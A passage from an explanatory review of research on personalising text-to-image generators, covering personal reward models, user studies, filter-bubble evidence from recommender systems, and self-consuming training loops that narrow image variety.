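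When the condition holds and providers can offer each user a different system, every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information all providers share. This guarantee can fail if each provider must offer everyone the same system. A provider might then withhold useful information from all its users because it dislikes what some of them would do with it. Collina and colleagues construct a stable outcome of this kind in which users gain almost nothing from the systems.

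Guaranteeing good results without personalisation requires a stronger condition and further assumptions. The condition is that some providers' aims are themselves close to a weighted sum of users' aims. Even then, a new user with unusual preferences can spoil the results for existing users, which doesn't happen when providers personalise.

Collina and colleagues tested how realistic the conditions are. They used survey opinions from demographic groups as the users' aims and language models as the providers. The weaker condition held approximately, and the fit improved with more providers, though some groups remained harder to match. Errors were about 40% larger for the stronger condition.

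The theory leaves out the cost of making a model, which often stops companies from serving a small group. It also treats open models as the same for everyone. But someone who likes woodcuts can adapt an open model by training a LoRA, so open models may serve minority tastes better than the theory implies. This mainly helps people who know how to train a LoRA or can find one someone else has made.

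### Tastes that no annotator holds

The methods require different work from annotators, so they also differ in how well they can serve a taste that no annotator shares.

| Method | Human judgements needed | Main extra cost | A taste no annotator holds | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group scores with max-min tuning | Choices linked by annotator | A score for each group | Missing from every score | Language models |
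| Nash learning | Comparisons of newly made pictures | Making and judging pictures throughout training | Gets no votes | Image models, judged by automatic scorers |
| Range of scores | Anonymous choices, or repeated ones to rule out noise | Little | Doesn't widen the range | Language models |
| Weights set by users | Separate judgements of each quality | Tuning for each quality | Available if the listed qualities cover it | Product features |
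| Varied batches | No more than usual | Several pictures per prompt | May appear by chance | One developer's account |
| Models with declared tastes | Examples of each look | A model or LoRA for each look | Users can add it | Products and theory |

Small teams of annotators will miss many tastes. If 1% of users share a taste and a developer recruits 50 users at random as annotators, there is about a 61% chance that none of them shares it. Pick-a-Pic's training choices came from 4,375 people, and about 44 of them would be expected to share such a taste. Even then, a developer may not notice the taste if they pool the choices without linking them to the people who made them.

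Varied batches and user-made LoRAs don't require an annotator with the right taste, but they work best when the base model was trained on similar images. Lee and colleagues therefore used aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor images, since a filter may mistake deliberate blur for a fault. They also grouped similar images and sampled from the groups to keep rare subjects and styles. They argue that an undesirable image can be worth keeping if its caption is accurate, because the model can then learn what to avoid. The captioned image could also help someone who wants that look to ask for it.

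## How well can a model learn one person's taste?

A model can try to learn what a user likes from the pictures they have rated or the choices they have made between pairs. It usually predicts that user's preferences better than a general score does, but sometimes by only a few percentage points, and it works best for people whose ratings it has already trained on. Researchers have rarely asked users whether they prefer the pictures made for them.

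### The subject and the look

Personalising an image generator often means teaching it a subject. Tools such as DreamBooth and Textual Inversion use a few photographs of a particular dog to teach the generator to draw that dog on a beach or in a spacesuit, and anyone who knows the dog can check the likeness.

A model personalises the look of its images by learning a user's preferences, such as muted colours or low camera angles, and applying them to any subject. Only the user can say whether the result suits them, so progress depends on records of what individual people like.

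### A list of numbers for each user

In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings from roughly 200 people in a dataset called PAMELA. They made 5,077 pictures with two recent generators, FLUX.2 and Nano Banana. About 2,000 were artworks and the rest were photographic scenes. Fifteen people rated each picture by moving a slider between "bad" and "excellent", and each person rated 365 pictures on average.

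The team trained a model to predict these ratings, together with ratings of the LAPIS artworks and the PARA photographs. The model takes in the picture, the prompt, a description of the picture and details such as the user's age and gender. It also has a user embedding for each person in the training data, a list of numbers that represents that person's taste. Training adjusts these numbers to bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the real ones. If Maria keeps rating woodcuts higher than the model predicts, training shifts her numbers to raise her predicted ratings for woodcuts.

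A new user has no embedding, so Maerten and colleagues place them among similar known users. They first summarise the pictures the new user has rated as a profile:

*p* = (*r*₁*v*₁ + *r*₂*v*₂ + … + *r*ₖ*v*ₖ) / (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₖ),

where *v*ᵢ is a list of numbers describing picture *i*, *r*ᵢ is the user's rating of it, and *k* is the number of rated pictures. Higher-rated pictures therefore count for more. The program computes the same kind of profile for every known user and finds the *K* users whose profiles are most similar to the new one. The new user's embedding is a weighted average of theirs:

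*e* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*_K *e*_K, with *w*ₙ = exp(*s*ₙ/τ) / [exp(*s*₁/τ) + … + exp(*s*_K/τ)].

Here *e*ₙ is the embedding of known user *n*, and *s*ₙ is the similarity between that user's profile and the new one, with a maximum of 1. τ controls how much extra weight the closest users get in the average. Maerten and colleagues used 15 rated pictures, five neighbours and a τ of 0.1. At that τ, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.95 counts about 1.65 times as much as one with 0.90.

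The profile is a crude summary of taste. A picture the user rated "poor" still moves the profile towards it, only less than one rated "excellent". Two people with identical tastes can therefore get different profiles if they rate different pictures.

### How much better are the predictions?

Maerten and colleagues tested the predictor on 27 people it had not trained on. It identified which of two pictures a person had rated higher with 66.3% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3 and 51.1% for the LAION aesthetic predictor. Many of the errors came from pairs with nearly equal ratings, where small differences are mostly noise. When the team left out near-ties, accuracy rose to almost 80%, and the lead over HPSv3 grew slightly.

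The two-point lead is weak evidence that personalisation works for new users, because the new predictor had learned from other people's ratings in the same study, while HPSv3 had never trained on PAMELA's ratings. An experiment in the paper's appendix isolates the effect of personalisation by training a version without user embeddings. Across all three datasets, removing the embeddings lowered accuracy for known users from 73.1% to 71.2% but raised it for new users from 70.6% to 71.9%. Placing new users among their neighbours therefore apparently made predictions for them less accurate.

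The 66.3% is also the best result from 11 reported combinations of settings, which Maerten and colleagues compared on the same test data. Accuracy ranged from 63.7% to 66.3%, and three combinations, all with 5 or 10 rated pictures per user, did worse than HPSv3. Using 20 or 25 rated pictures lowered it to about 65%. More information about a user shouldn't make predictions worse, so either the profiles use it badly or differences of this size are partly chance.

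A more direct test uses pairs of pictures on which users disagree. If one person prefers picture A and another prefers picture B, any single score predicts only one of their choices correctly, so its accuracy is 50%. On these pairs, the personalised predictor was right 61.4% of the time for known users and 55.2% for new ones. The 50% baseline assumes that both sides of each disagreement count equally. If the test included more people from the larger side, a score that followed the majority would also do better than 50%.

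These results suggest that the model learned something about the known users' tastes. The evidence for new users is weaker, because the roughly 13,000 preferences in that test came from only 27 people.

### Reasoning from a few examples

A vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, can work directly from a user's choices, without learning an embedding for that user. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) does this with a reward model called PIGReward. For each pair the user has already judged, one vision-language model explains why the user might have preferred the chosen picture. A second one takes these explanations and a new pair, and lists the qualities that seem to matter to this user, such as natural light or imaginative storytelling. It then scores both pictures on each quality and combines the scores. The system needs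 no retraining for a new user, and its accuracy rose steadily as the number of examples grew from one to eight.

Lee and colleagues also built a test called PIGBench, for which 75 people each ranked 5 to 15 sets of four pictures. PIGReward's accuracy on this test was 84.9%, compared with 67.9% for the best reward model that didn't use the person's earlier choices. On Pick-a-Pic, PIGReward's accuracy was only 63.8%.

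The PIGBench result is uncertain because the test may have been small. The accuracies reported for the different models are all consistent with a test of just 53 pairs, with ties counted as half correct. If the test did have 53 pairs, PIGReward got 45 of them right, and its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 92%.

PIGBench also makes personal differences unusually easy to detect. GPT-4o expanded each short prompt into four versions that differed in both style and content, and the team removed sets that people seemed unlikely to disagree about. A model could therefore do well by learning which subjects someone likes, without learning much about which styles they prefer.

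Lee and colleagues say they built PIGBench partly because Pick-a-Pic was designed to capture general preferences and lacks distinct variation between users. That might help explain PIGReward's lower score on Pick-a-Pic, although a later study found a good deal of variation in that dataset.

### Fitting a set of weights for each user

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, score every picture on the same 50 dimensions and learn how much each dimension matters to each user. To find the dimensions, they had a vision-language model label 50,000 Pick-a-Pic images for about 512 attributes, including art styles, colour palettes and moods. One network compressed these labels into 50 numbers, and another learned to score new pictures on the resulting dimensions. A user's personal score for a picture is

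score = λ₁*s*₁ + λ₂*s*₂ + … + λ₅₀*s*₅₀,

where each *s* is the picture's score on one dimension and each λ is the weight this user gives it. The program finds the weights that make the user's past choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. Each weight is the sum of a value shared by everyone and a personal departure from it, and a penalty keeps the departures small unless the user's choices support them.

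Suppose the only dimensions are gloss and grain, with shared weights of 0.8 and 0.3. A glossy picture scores 1 on gloss and 0 on grain, and a grainy one scores 0 on gloss and 1 on grain. Under the shared weights, the glossy picture's total is 0.5 higher, which gives it a 62% chance of being chosen. If Maria's departures from the shared weights are −0.7 and +0.6, her own weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Under her weights, the grainy picture's total is 0.8 higher, so the model predicts that she will choose it 69% of the time.

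Bai and colleagues tested the method, PAT, on the 631 people in Pick-a-Pic's training set who had made the most choices. They held back 50 choices from each person and fitted the weights to the rest. PAT predicted about 77% of the held-back choices, compared with about 69% when everyone had the same weights. Personal weights raised accuracy by at least 5.5 percentage points even for people with only 11 to 20 choices to learn from.

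Some of this gain may come from the model recognising pictures rather than learning taste. Pick-a-Pic's app kept the winning picture on screen and replaced the loser, so the same picture often appears in several of a user's comparisons. If the held-back choices were a random sample, many would involve pictures already used to set that user's weights. Holding back every comparison from some prompts would give a cleaner test.

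A model can also predict a user's choices well while misjudging the weights behind them. Bai and colleagues simulated users who judged pictures by a mix of five existing measures, including colourfulness and PickScore. One user's true weights were 0.24, 0.11, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.22, but the fitted weights averaged 0.17, 0.00, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.44. A service that used the fitted weights to describe this user's taste would wrongly say they didn't care about the second measure. Yet weights fitted this way predicted around 90% of the simulated choices. Measures of image quality overlap, so quite different weights can lead to the same choices.

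### Making pictures for one user

PAT can guide an ordinary generator without changing it or requiring a separate model for each user. For each prompt, the program adjusts the starting noise in 30 small steps, each of which raises the finished picture's personal score. This takes extra computing for every picture.

In *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead train the generator to use information about the user. A vision-language model turns a few of the user's choices into an embedding, and extra layers in the generator, Stable Cascade, use the embedding along with the prompt. They tune these layers with direct preference optimisation on choices from many users. Each choice comes with its user's embedding, so the generator can learn to make polished pictures for one person and grainy ones for another.

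With four examples from each new user, Dang and colleagues' tuned generator beat the original Stable Cascade in 76% of comparisons on average, as judged by GPT-4o. But preference tuning can make pictures better for most people, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning each user's taste. To find out, the researchers would need to compare each user's pictures with pictures made for someone else.

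Four choices also carry little information. They have only 16 possible outcomes, so if everyone saw the same four pairs, a model could sort people into at most 16 groups. If about 85% of choices reflect a person's stable taste, as the laboratory data on noise suggest, there is nearly an even chance that at least one of the four does not.

Bai and colleagues compared several methods on the same generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. PAT beat the untuned generator in 63.0% of comparisons, their own version of Dang and colleagues' method in 58.5%, and adding a written description of the user's taste to the prompt in 55.7%. PAT's pictures scored no better than the untuned generator's on PickScore, HPSv2 and other general measures, so its advantage probably didn't come from a general improvement in quality.

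However, none of the 631 users saw these pictures. GPT-5.5 wrote a profile of each user from ten of their recorded choices, then judged which picture fitted the profile better. The test therefore shows that PAT's estimate of a user's taste tends to agree with GPT-5.5's, and both could be wrong in the same way.

In *PIPE*, Ryu, Hsu and colleagues combine parts of both approaches. They describe each user as a weighted mix of several base types, fit the weights to the user's choices, and tune the generator to use the resulting mix. They report a win rate of 66.2% against the untuned SDXL generator and 63.2% against Dang and colleagues' method.

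### Do people prefer the pictures made for them?

Maerten and colleagues tested this with six people whose ratings they had used to train their predictor. They tailored pictures to each person in rounds. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, FLUX.2-dev made a picture from each, and the predictor estimated how that person would rate each picture. The prompt with the highest score became the example for the next round of variations, for up to five rounds. The participants compared pictures from 18 prompts without knowing how each picture had been made.

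The team turned the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. The last column shows how often the picture tuned to the viewer would win, based on these scores.

| Picture | Score | Viewer's own version wins |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer | 1065 | – |
| Tuned to another user | 1038 | 54% |
| Untuned | 1016 | 57% |
| Tuned with HPSv3 | 959 | 65% |
| Tuned with Q-Align, another general scorer | 922 | 69% |

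Pictures tuned to someone else also did better than untuned ones, by 22 points, and pictures tuned to the viewer gained another 27. On these estimates, slightly more than half of the 49-point gain over untuned pictures was personal, and the rest came from changes that suited other people too.

The personal part is the less certain of the two. The viewer's own version and other users' versions both had 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap with the untuned picture's, but Maerten and colleagues don't say whether those two intervals overlap with each other.

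Each prompt had nine pictures, which makes 36 possible pairs, and five of those pairs compared the viewer's own version with someone else's. If every pair appeared equally often, about 1,060 of the 7,650 comparisons were of this kind. If every judgement were also independent, the true figure behind the 54% would be roughly between 51% and 57%. But the judgements came from six people and 18 prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger, and the personal advantage could be close to zero.

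HPSv3 is only one general score, so its poor results don't show that general scores are useless for tuning. Tuning prompts to raise the HPSv3 score produced the oversaturated look that many people associate with AI. A better comparison would tune pictures with Maerten and colleagues' predictor after removing all its information about the user.

Tuning also changed what some of the pictures showed. The language model had instructions to keep the content the same, but a prompt for raw concrete walls with hanging plants led to a misty forest for one user and a city street for another. Some participants may therefore have preferred the tuned pictures for their subject rather than their look.

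Lee and colleagues also tested their method with human judges, the same people who had ranked the PIGBench pictures. The judges preferred pictures from prompts tuned to their own tastes over those from the plain prompts and those from prompts improved by a general-purpose tool. The comparison included no pictures tuned to other users, so it can't show how much of the gain came from personalization either.

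### Data from real use

Most of these data come from people who were asked to judge pictures. *ImageGem* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead uses records of what people chose to make on Civitai, a site where users share pictures and LoRAs. After safety filtering, the dataset has about 4.9 million images and 242,000 LoRAs from some 57,000 users.

Such records are plentiful but harder to interpret than ratings. Someone who uses an anime LoRA might love anime, or might have needed one anime picture for a friend. Civitai's users can also react to a picture with a heart or a thumbs-up, but the dataset gives only the total for each picture, not who reacted. The team used HPSv2 to choose pairs of better and worse pictures for ordinary preference tuning, so those pairs reflect an existing general score rather than the tastes of Civitai's users.

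Past behaviour helps predict what people will use next. Guo and colleagues tested several recommendation methods on about 54,000 LoRAs. The best method, which considers the order of a user's past choices, included the user's next LoRA in its top ten suggestions 18% of the time. A simpler method based on similar users did so 10% of the time. The test excluded people with fewer than three recorded interactions.

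Guo and colleagues also tried to create personal LoRAs. A LoRA is a set of numbers, so a program can treat each one as a point in space and look for the direction that leads from LoRAs a user would dislike to ones they would like. Moving a LoRA in that direction should make its pictures suit the user better. They demonstrated this for only a few users and used AI models to judge the results. They also defined each user's taste by a single cluster of similar pictures, which ignores anything else the user likes.

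### Guessing taste from age and gender

Before a new user has rated anything, a service may know only their age, gender or country. Maerten and colleagues tested what their predictor had learned about age by averaging the embeddings of people in each age range and tuning pictures to each average. Pictures tuned to younger users consistently had more saturated colours.

They conclude that general reward models score saturated images higher because they have learned the tastes of the groups that dominate their training data. This is plausible, since most of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. But the experiment shows only predictions of what people of different ages like, because no younger or older participants judged these pictures. Removing demographic details also lowered prediction accuracy for new users by only about 0.3 percentage points.

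Such guesses can be harmful when general-purpose AI models make them. For *AesBiasBench*, Li and colleagues asked 19 vision-language models from 2025 or earlier to judge the technical quality, appeal and emotional effect of photographs in PARA, first with no information about the viewer and then with the viewer's gender, age or education. Without that information, 17 of the 19 gave answers closer to women's than to men's on all three tasks. When judging appeal, 17 came closest to people aged 22 to 25, and 17 to people with a university education.

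Telling the models the viewer's gender reversed the pattern for emotions, and 17 models then matched men best, mostly because they got worse at predicting women's reactions. Of the 15 models Li and colleagues give details for, 13 matched women's real answers less well than before. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest drop. Its similarity score for women fell by 0.38, while its score for men rose by only 0.03. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted fear more often for women, for younger people and for people with less education.

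Li and colleagues tested one model family at six sizes and found that larger models changed their answers less from group to group. Newer models may therefore stereotype less, but a developer would need to check this before using one to guess a user's taste.

### People unlike anyone in the training data

A new user whose taste resembles that of many known users is fairly easy to place, but PAMELA's formula has no good way to place someone whose taste is unlike everyone else's. All the weights are positive and add up to 1, so each number in the new user's embedding must lie between the lowest and highest values among the neighbours. If one number represented how much a user likes grain, and the five neighbours' values ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, a new user whose true value was 0.9 would get at most 0.4.

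The formula's weights also don't show when this happens. Five neighbours each get a weight of 0.2 whether their similarities are all 0.95 or all 0.3. A developer could check the similarities before normalising them and fall back on the shared default when they are all low.

People with rare tastes will often have too few neighbours. If 1% of the population shares a taste, the chance that at least five of the 156 people in PAMELA's training set share it is about 2%, so an average over five neighbours would almost always include people who don't. The LAPIS and PARA raters might provide more neighbours, but they judged artworks and photographs rather than generated pictures.

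PAT can represent unusual tastes more easily because a user's weights can be negative or larger than anyone else's. It can score images suitably for a user who dislikes what most people like, if its 50 dimensions capture the qualities that user cares about. Its list of about 512 attributes covers many such qualities, but the tastes of someone who cares about a quality missing from the list will be hard to represent.

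PIGReward can describe qualities in words, so in principle it isn't limited to a fixed list of them. But its training examples came from GPT-4o, which used explanations of a person's past choices to predict which of two new pictures they would choose. Lee and colleagues discarded the examples in which GPT-4o predicted wrongly. Some of those would have been careless choices, but others probably came from people whose tastes were hard to infer, so PIGReward had fewer examples from such people to learn from.

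The tests over-represent people who are easier to serve. The 631 users in Bai and colleagues' test each needed at least 61 recorded choices to be included. Someone who disliked the images from Pick-a-Pic's generators would probably have stopped using the app long before reaching that number.

Average accuracy can also hide losses for unusual users. If nine in ten of PAMELA's new users gained 3.3 percentage points over HPSv3 and the tenth lost 10, the average gain would still be about two points. Researchers could check for this by grouping test users by how far their ratings depart from the average, then reporting accuracy for each group.

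## Does personalisation narrow what people see?

Personalisation can reduce the variety each person sees while increasing it across the population. Once a generator has learned that Maria likes woodcuts, it will make them whenever her prompts don't specify a style. She may like every picture and still, after a few months, have seen hardly any other style. A neighbour who prefers glossy pictures will get those, so together the two see more variety than they would under one shared default.

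### Two kinds of variety

A common measure of variety is entropy, which is counted in bits. It is the sum, over all styles, of each style's share of the pictures multiplied by log₂(1/share). If every picture has the same style, the entropy is 0 bits. Two equally common styles give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits.

Suppose there are four styles, and four equally large groups of users each prefer a different one.

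| What the generator makes | Across the population | For each person |
|---|---|---|
| One default style for everyone | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Only each person's preferred style | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 75% preferred style, the rest spread evenly | 2 bits | 1.2 bits |
| All four styles equally often for everyone | 2 bits | 2 bits |

In the third row, each of the other styles makes up about 8.3% of a person's pictures. The entropy of that person's pictures is 0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 3 × 0.083 × log₂(12), or about 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 bits. The population's entropy is still 2 bits because the four styles appear equally often overall. The last row has the most variety, but three pictures in four have a look the user likes less, so more variety isn't always better.

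If one group makes up 70% of users and the other three 10% each, full personalisation gives 1.4 bits of variety across the population. The 75% mix gives 1.7 bits, so it increases variety both for each person and across the population. The results also depend on which features are counted. A person who gets only woodcuts has 0 bits of variety in style, however much the subjects differ.

### The filter-bubble hypothesis

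The legal scholar Cass Sunstein predicted that people with a huge choice of sources would end up in "echo chambers", hearing mostly opinions like their own. In 2011, the writer Eli Pariser described a "filter bubble", in which software does the selecting. It learns what someone likes and shows them more of it, so they see little else. Both were concerned mainly with news and politics, but researchers have tested the idea on films, music and shopping too.

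In *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), Tien Nguyen, Hui and colleagues tested whether personalisation narrows what people see on MovieLens, a site that recommends films. They divided each user's later ratings into blocks of ten and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. They then compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who had taken none. The films within a block became more alike over time in both groups, but the change was smaller among users who took recommendations. The paper suggests that narrowing is a natural result of developing preferences. However, users chose whether to follow recommendations, so those who did may have been more adventurous to begin with.

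Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, reproduced the pattern in a simulation. Each simulated user chose increasingly similar items even without recommendations. Recommendations widened each user's choices but made different users' choices more alike.

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, studied three months of browsing by 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. They rated each outlet by the estimated share of its readers who voted Republican, then measured how far apart two random readers' usual outlets were on that scale. For opinion pieces, the distance was 0.13 when people went directly to a news site, 0.17 when they arrived through social media and 0.20 when they used a search engine. Yet social media and search also exposed people to more news from the side they liked less. Most readers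 had narrow habits even without an algorithm, since 78% got the majority of their news from one publication.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes the best experiment for comparing personalisation with a shared default. For two weeks in 2019, Spotify showed a shelf of ten podcast suggestions to 852,937 users who had never streamed a podcast on the service. A randomly chosen group got podcasts that a model had picked based on their music listening. The rest got the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age group, gender and country.

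The personalised shelf increased podcast streams by 29%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, each person's listening was less varied with personalisation (its entropy across 13 categories was about 11.5% lower). But listeners also differed more from one another with personalisation, by 6% on one measure.

The drop in individual variety is a little less certain than one would expect from such a large experiment, because personalisation also changed who started listening. Holtz and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found a similar drop of 11.3%. When they included everyone and counted non-listeners as zero, average entropy rose by 21%, because many more people tried a podcast. The effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended.

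### Why the studies disagree

The MovieLens study compared personalised recommendations with what people found for themselves, while the Spotify study compared them with a list of popular podcasts. A recommender that points people to popular items outside their usual habits can widen the range each person sees and make it more like what others see. One that replaces a popular list with personalised choices can narrow that range and make it less like what others see.

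The effect also depends on the algorithm. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated two years of choices, starting from real purchases on Amazon and listening records from Last.fm. They tested eight recommenders and varied how often simulated users followed the recommendations. On Amazon, full reliance on one recommender raised the concentration of purchases on popular items from 0.71 to 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Another recommender also sent users to less popular items.

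Barlacchi and colleagues also report that individual variety fell over time, however often people followed recommendations. It fell even for simulated people who ignored them altogether, so the recommender can't have caused all of the decline. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, captures how unevenly someone's consumption is divided among the items they have consumed. Someone who only ever buys coffee gets the best possible score, better than someone who keeps trying new products but buys a few favourites every week. Some of the measured decline may therefore come from repeat purchases of favourites adding up over time.

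Developers can also design personalisation to limit the narrowing. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, tested a form of news personalisation meant to respect editorial goals. This approach increased the diversity of content and directed less attention to already popular articles.

### What carries over to image generators

Spotify's comparison is the closest to the choice an image service faces, but its popular list contained ten different podcasts, whereas a generator's shared default may have only one look. Personalisation narrows what someone sees only if the default was varied. In the example, each person sees 0 bits of variety under both the single default and full personalisation, but personalisation gives them a style they like better.

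People also control a generator more directly than a recommender. Someone who is tired of woodcuts can ask for a watercolour, if they know the word and the generator follows the request. But users of a generator can't browse a catalogue of the pictures it could make, as users of a recommender usually can, so someone who has never seen a style may not realise they could ask for it.

The political worry about personalisation applies only partly to generated images. A reader who never meets opposing arguments may hold false beliefs, but seeing only woodcuts doesn't misinform anyone. The danger would be greater if a user's profile influenced what the pictures show, such as who appears as a surgeon, and not just their style.

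There seems to be no direct evidence on whether personalised image generators narrow what people see. *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that its system could reinforce aesthetic "filter bubbles", but does not measure this effect. Tests of personalised generators so far have measured which picture a person prefers at the time of the test. To measure narrowing, researchers would have to assign users at random to a personal or a shared default, follow them for months, and record both kinds of variety.

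In one check on the PAMELA predictor, Maerten and colleagues tuned a prompt for the same user twice, letting the language model propose different wordings each time, and got a similar look in both runs. They wanted this consistency because it suggests that the tuning had found something about the user and not random variation. It is also a hint of narrowing, since a user who starts again from the same prompt may get much the same picture. But both runs used the same starting noise in the generator, which on its own makes pictures more alike.

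### When everyone uses the same model

A shared model can make a whole population's pictures more alike, even when each person's own work improves. This homogenisation is the opposite danger to the filter bubble. Doshi and Hauser's 2024 study is titled *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites similar evidence that nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on contested questions when writers used a language model extensively.

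Image generators tend to repeat subjects as well as styles. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 made three pictures for "marriage" and three for "freedom". Wedding rings and hearts recurred in the marriage pictures, and open arms or released birds in the freedom pictures. Other models made different pictures, so the prompts didn't require these symbols. But three pictures per word can only illustrate the tendency.

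*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that very different prompts could produce nearly the same picture if the model didn't recognise their words. One such picture showed a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Adding style words changed the picture's appearance, but the woman and the bird remained. Personalising style may therefore do little to reduce repeated subjects, and two users could get the same subject in different styles.

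Users also contribute to the sameness of images. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that people's prompts grew more alike as they participated more, and that similar prompts were associated with less varied pictures. People share and copy prompts that work, so their images could become more alike even if the generator had no strong default.

The most striking demonstration involves no people. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Åström and Schossau (2025) had Stable Diffusion XL make a picture from a prompt. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. They repeated this 100 times from each of 100 deliberately varied prompts, at seven levels of randomness in the descriptions, which gave 700 runs.

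Across the runs, the final pictures repeatedly showed stormy lighthouses, cathedral interiors, city streets at night and palatial rooms. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music" and sort it into 12 motifs. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library and ended with a luxurious red room.

The count of 12 motifs is less certain than the convergence. It comes from a program that groups descriptions into clusters and a rule of thumb for choosing the number of clusters. The same method produced 14 or more clusters within each of the seven settings. Pooling the settings can't remove motifs, so the smaller total reflects the method. The instruction to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may also have favoured storms and grand interiors.

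The team found convergence again with other combinations of four image generators and four describing models. The describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how far descriptions moved at each step, while the image generator accounted for only 0.2%. This is relevant to services that use a language model to expand short prompts, but such a service normally makes one pass rather than a hundred, and its users can reject images of things they didn't ask for.

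### Training on the pictures people pick

In these loops, the models never change. A slower loop arises when developers train new models on pictures that users selected from the output of old ones. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives Midjourney as an example. Midjourney makes four pictures for a prompt, and the user enlarges a favourite. The public collection JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, and developers can train on it.

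Ferbach and colleagues model this as a repeated process. The generator makes several candidates, a user picks one with a probability that follows a multi-picture version of the Bradley–Terry formula, and the next generator learns to imitate the picks. If the user chooses from a very large number of candidates, then

new share of a picture = old share × e^(score) / average of e^(score).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a favoured style by a constant. If the constant is 1.5 and the style starts at 60%, its odds go from 1.5 to 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 over three rounds, and its share rises to 69%, 77% and 84%. With only four candidates to choose from, the same preference raises the share to 67%, 74% and 79%. The process provably ends with only the highest-scoring pictures left. With very many candidates, ten rounds have the same effect as one round of preference tuning with a closeness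 penalty of 0.1, without anyone training a reward model.

They also ran the loop on small photographs of ten kinds of object. When the simulated user favoured aeroplanes, aeroplanes dominated within ten rounds. In another test, the user favoured pictures that a classifier recognised with confidence, whatever they showed. The numbers of each kind still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. A preference for clear pictures could reduce the variety of subjects in the same way.

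Mixing in real pictures limits the effect. In the example with the constant of 1.5, if half of each round's training data comes from a fixed collection where the style has a 60% share, the style's share settles at 68% instead of approaching 100%. The team's experiment kept the ten kinds roughly equal when real pictures made up two-thirds of the data. Their proof that the model stays close to the original applies when selected pictures make up less than 1/*K* of the data, where *K* is the number of candidates (a quarter for a grid of four). *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) adds that a limited amount of real data didn't protect a model from people who selected pictures maliciously.

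### What happens to a minority's picks?

Ferbach and colleagues assume that everyone scores images the same way. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) studies the loop when users' preferences differ, and treats real data as a stabiliser in that case too. A simple example shows why the number of candidates matters when preferences differ.

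Suppose 60% of users always pick a polished picture if they see one, and 40% always pick a grainy one. With two candidates per prompt, the share of polished pictures rises from 60% to 65%, then 69%, then 74%, and eventually reaches 100%. With four candidates, it settles at about 68%. Grainy pictures remain because a larger set is more likely to include one for the minority to pick.

When a style is rare, the chance that it appears among *K* candidates is about *K* times its share. If a fraction *m* of users always pick it when it appears, its share is multiplied by about *m* × *K* each round, so the style survives if *m* is greater than 1/*K*. With four candidates, it survives if 40% of users always pick it, but not if only 10% do.

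### A separate loop for each user

If each user's picks train only their own version of the generator, the majority can't crowd out Maria's woodcuts. If tastes stayed fixed, each version would converge on the looks its user likes best among those it could already make. Each person would then see less variety, although the population as a whole would keep its variety, as with full personalisation in the first example. No version would produce a style that the original generator never produces.

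Tastes may also move towards what people see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the model by shifting the user's preference, after each round, part of the way towards the generator's current average picture. If training uses only selected pictures, any single picture could become the final state, and one with a large enough early lead will. With enough real data in each round, the process reaches the same final state wherever it starts.

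The theory covers one model and one shared taste, but a simplified version can be applied to Maria. If 10% of her pictures are grainy at first and her preference multiplies the odds of grain by 1.5 each round, most of her pictures would be grainy after six rounds, provided her taste stayed fixed. But her preference might also move a fifth of the way each round towards what she sees, on a scale from −1 for all gloss to +1 for all grain. The grainy share would then rise to 17% in three rounds before falling towards zero, and she would end up preferring gloss.

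If everyone's personalisation starts from the same glossy default, it could leave each person seeing no variety and produce little across the population, even though every user would be satisfied. Whether this happens depends on how quickly tastes change. In the Spotify experiment, listening mostly returned to normal after two weeks of personalised suggestions, which suggests little lasting change. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions, but that evidence doesn't cover visual tastes such as a liking for grain.

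### Tastes that change

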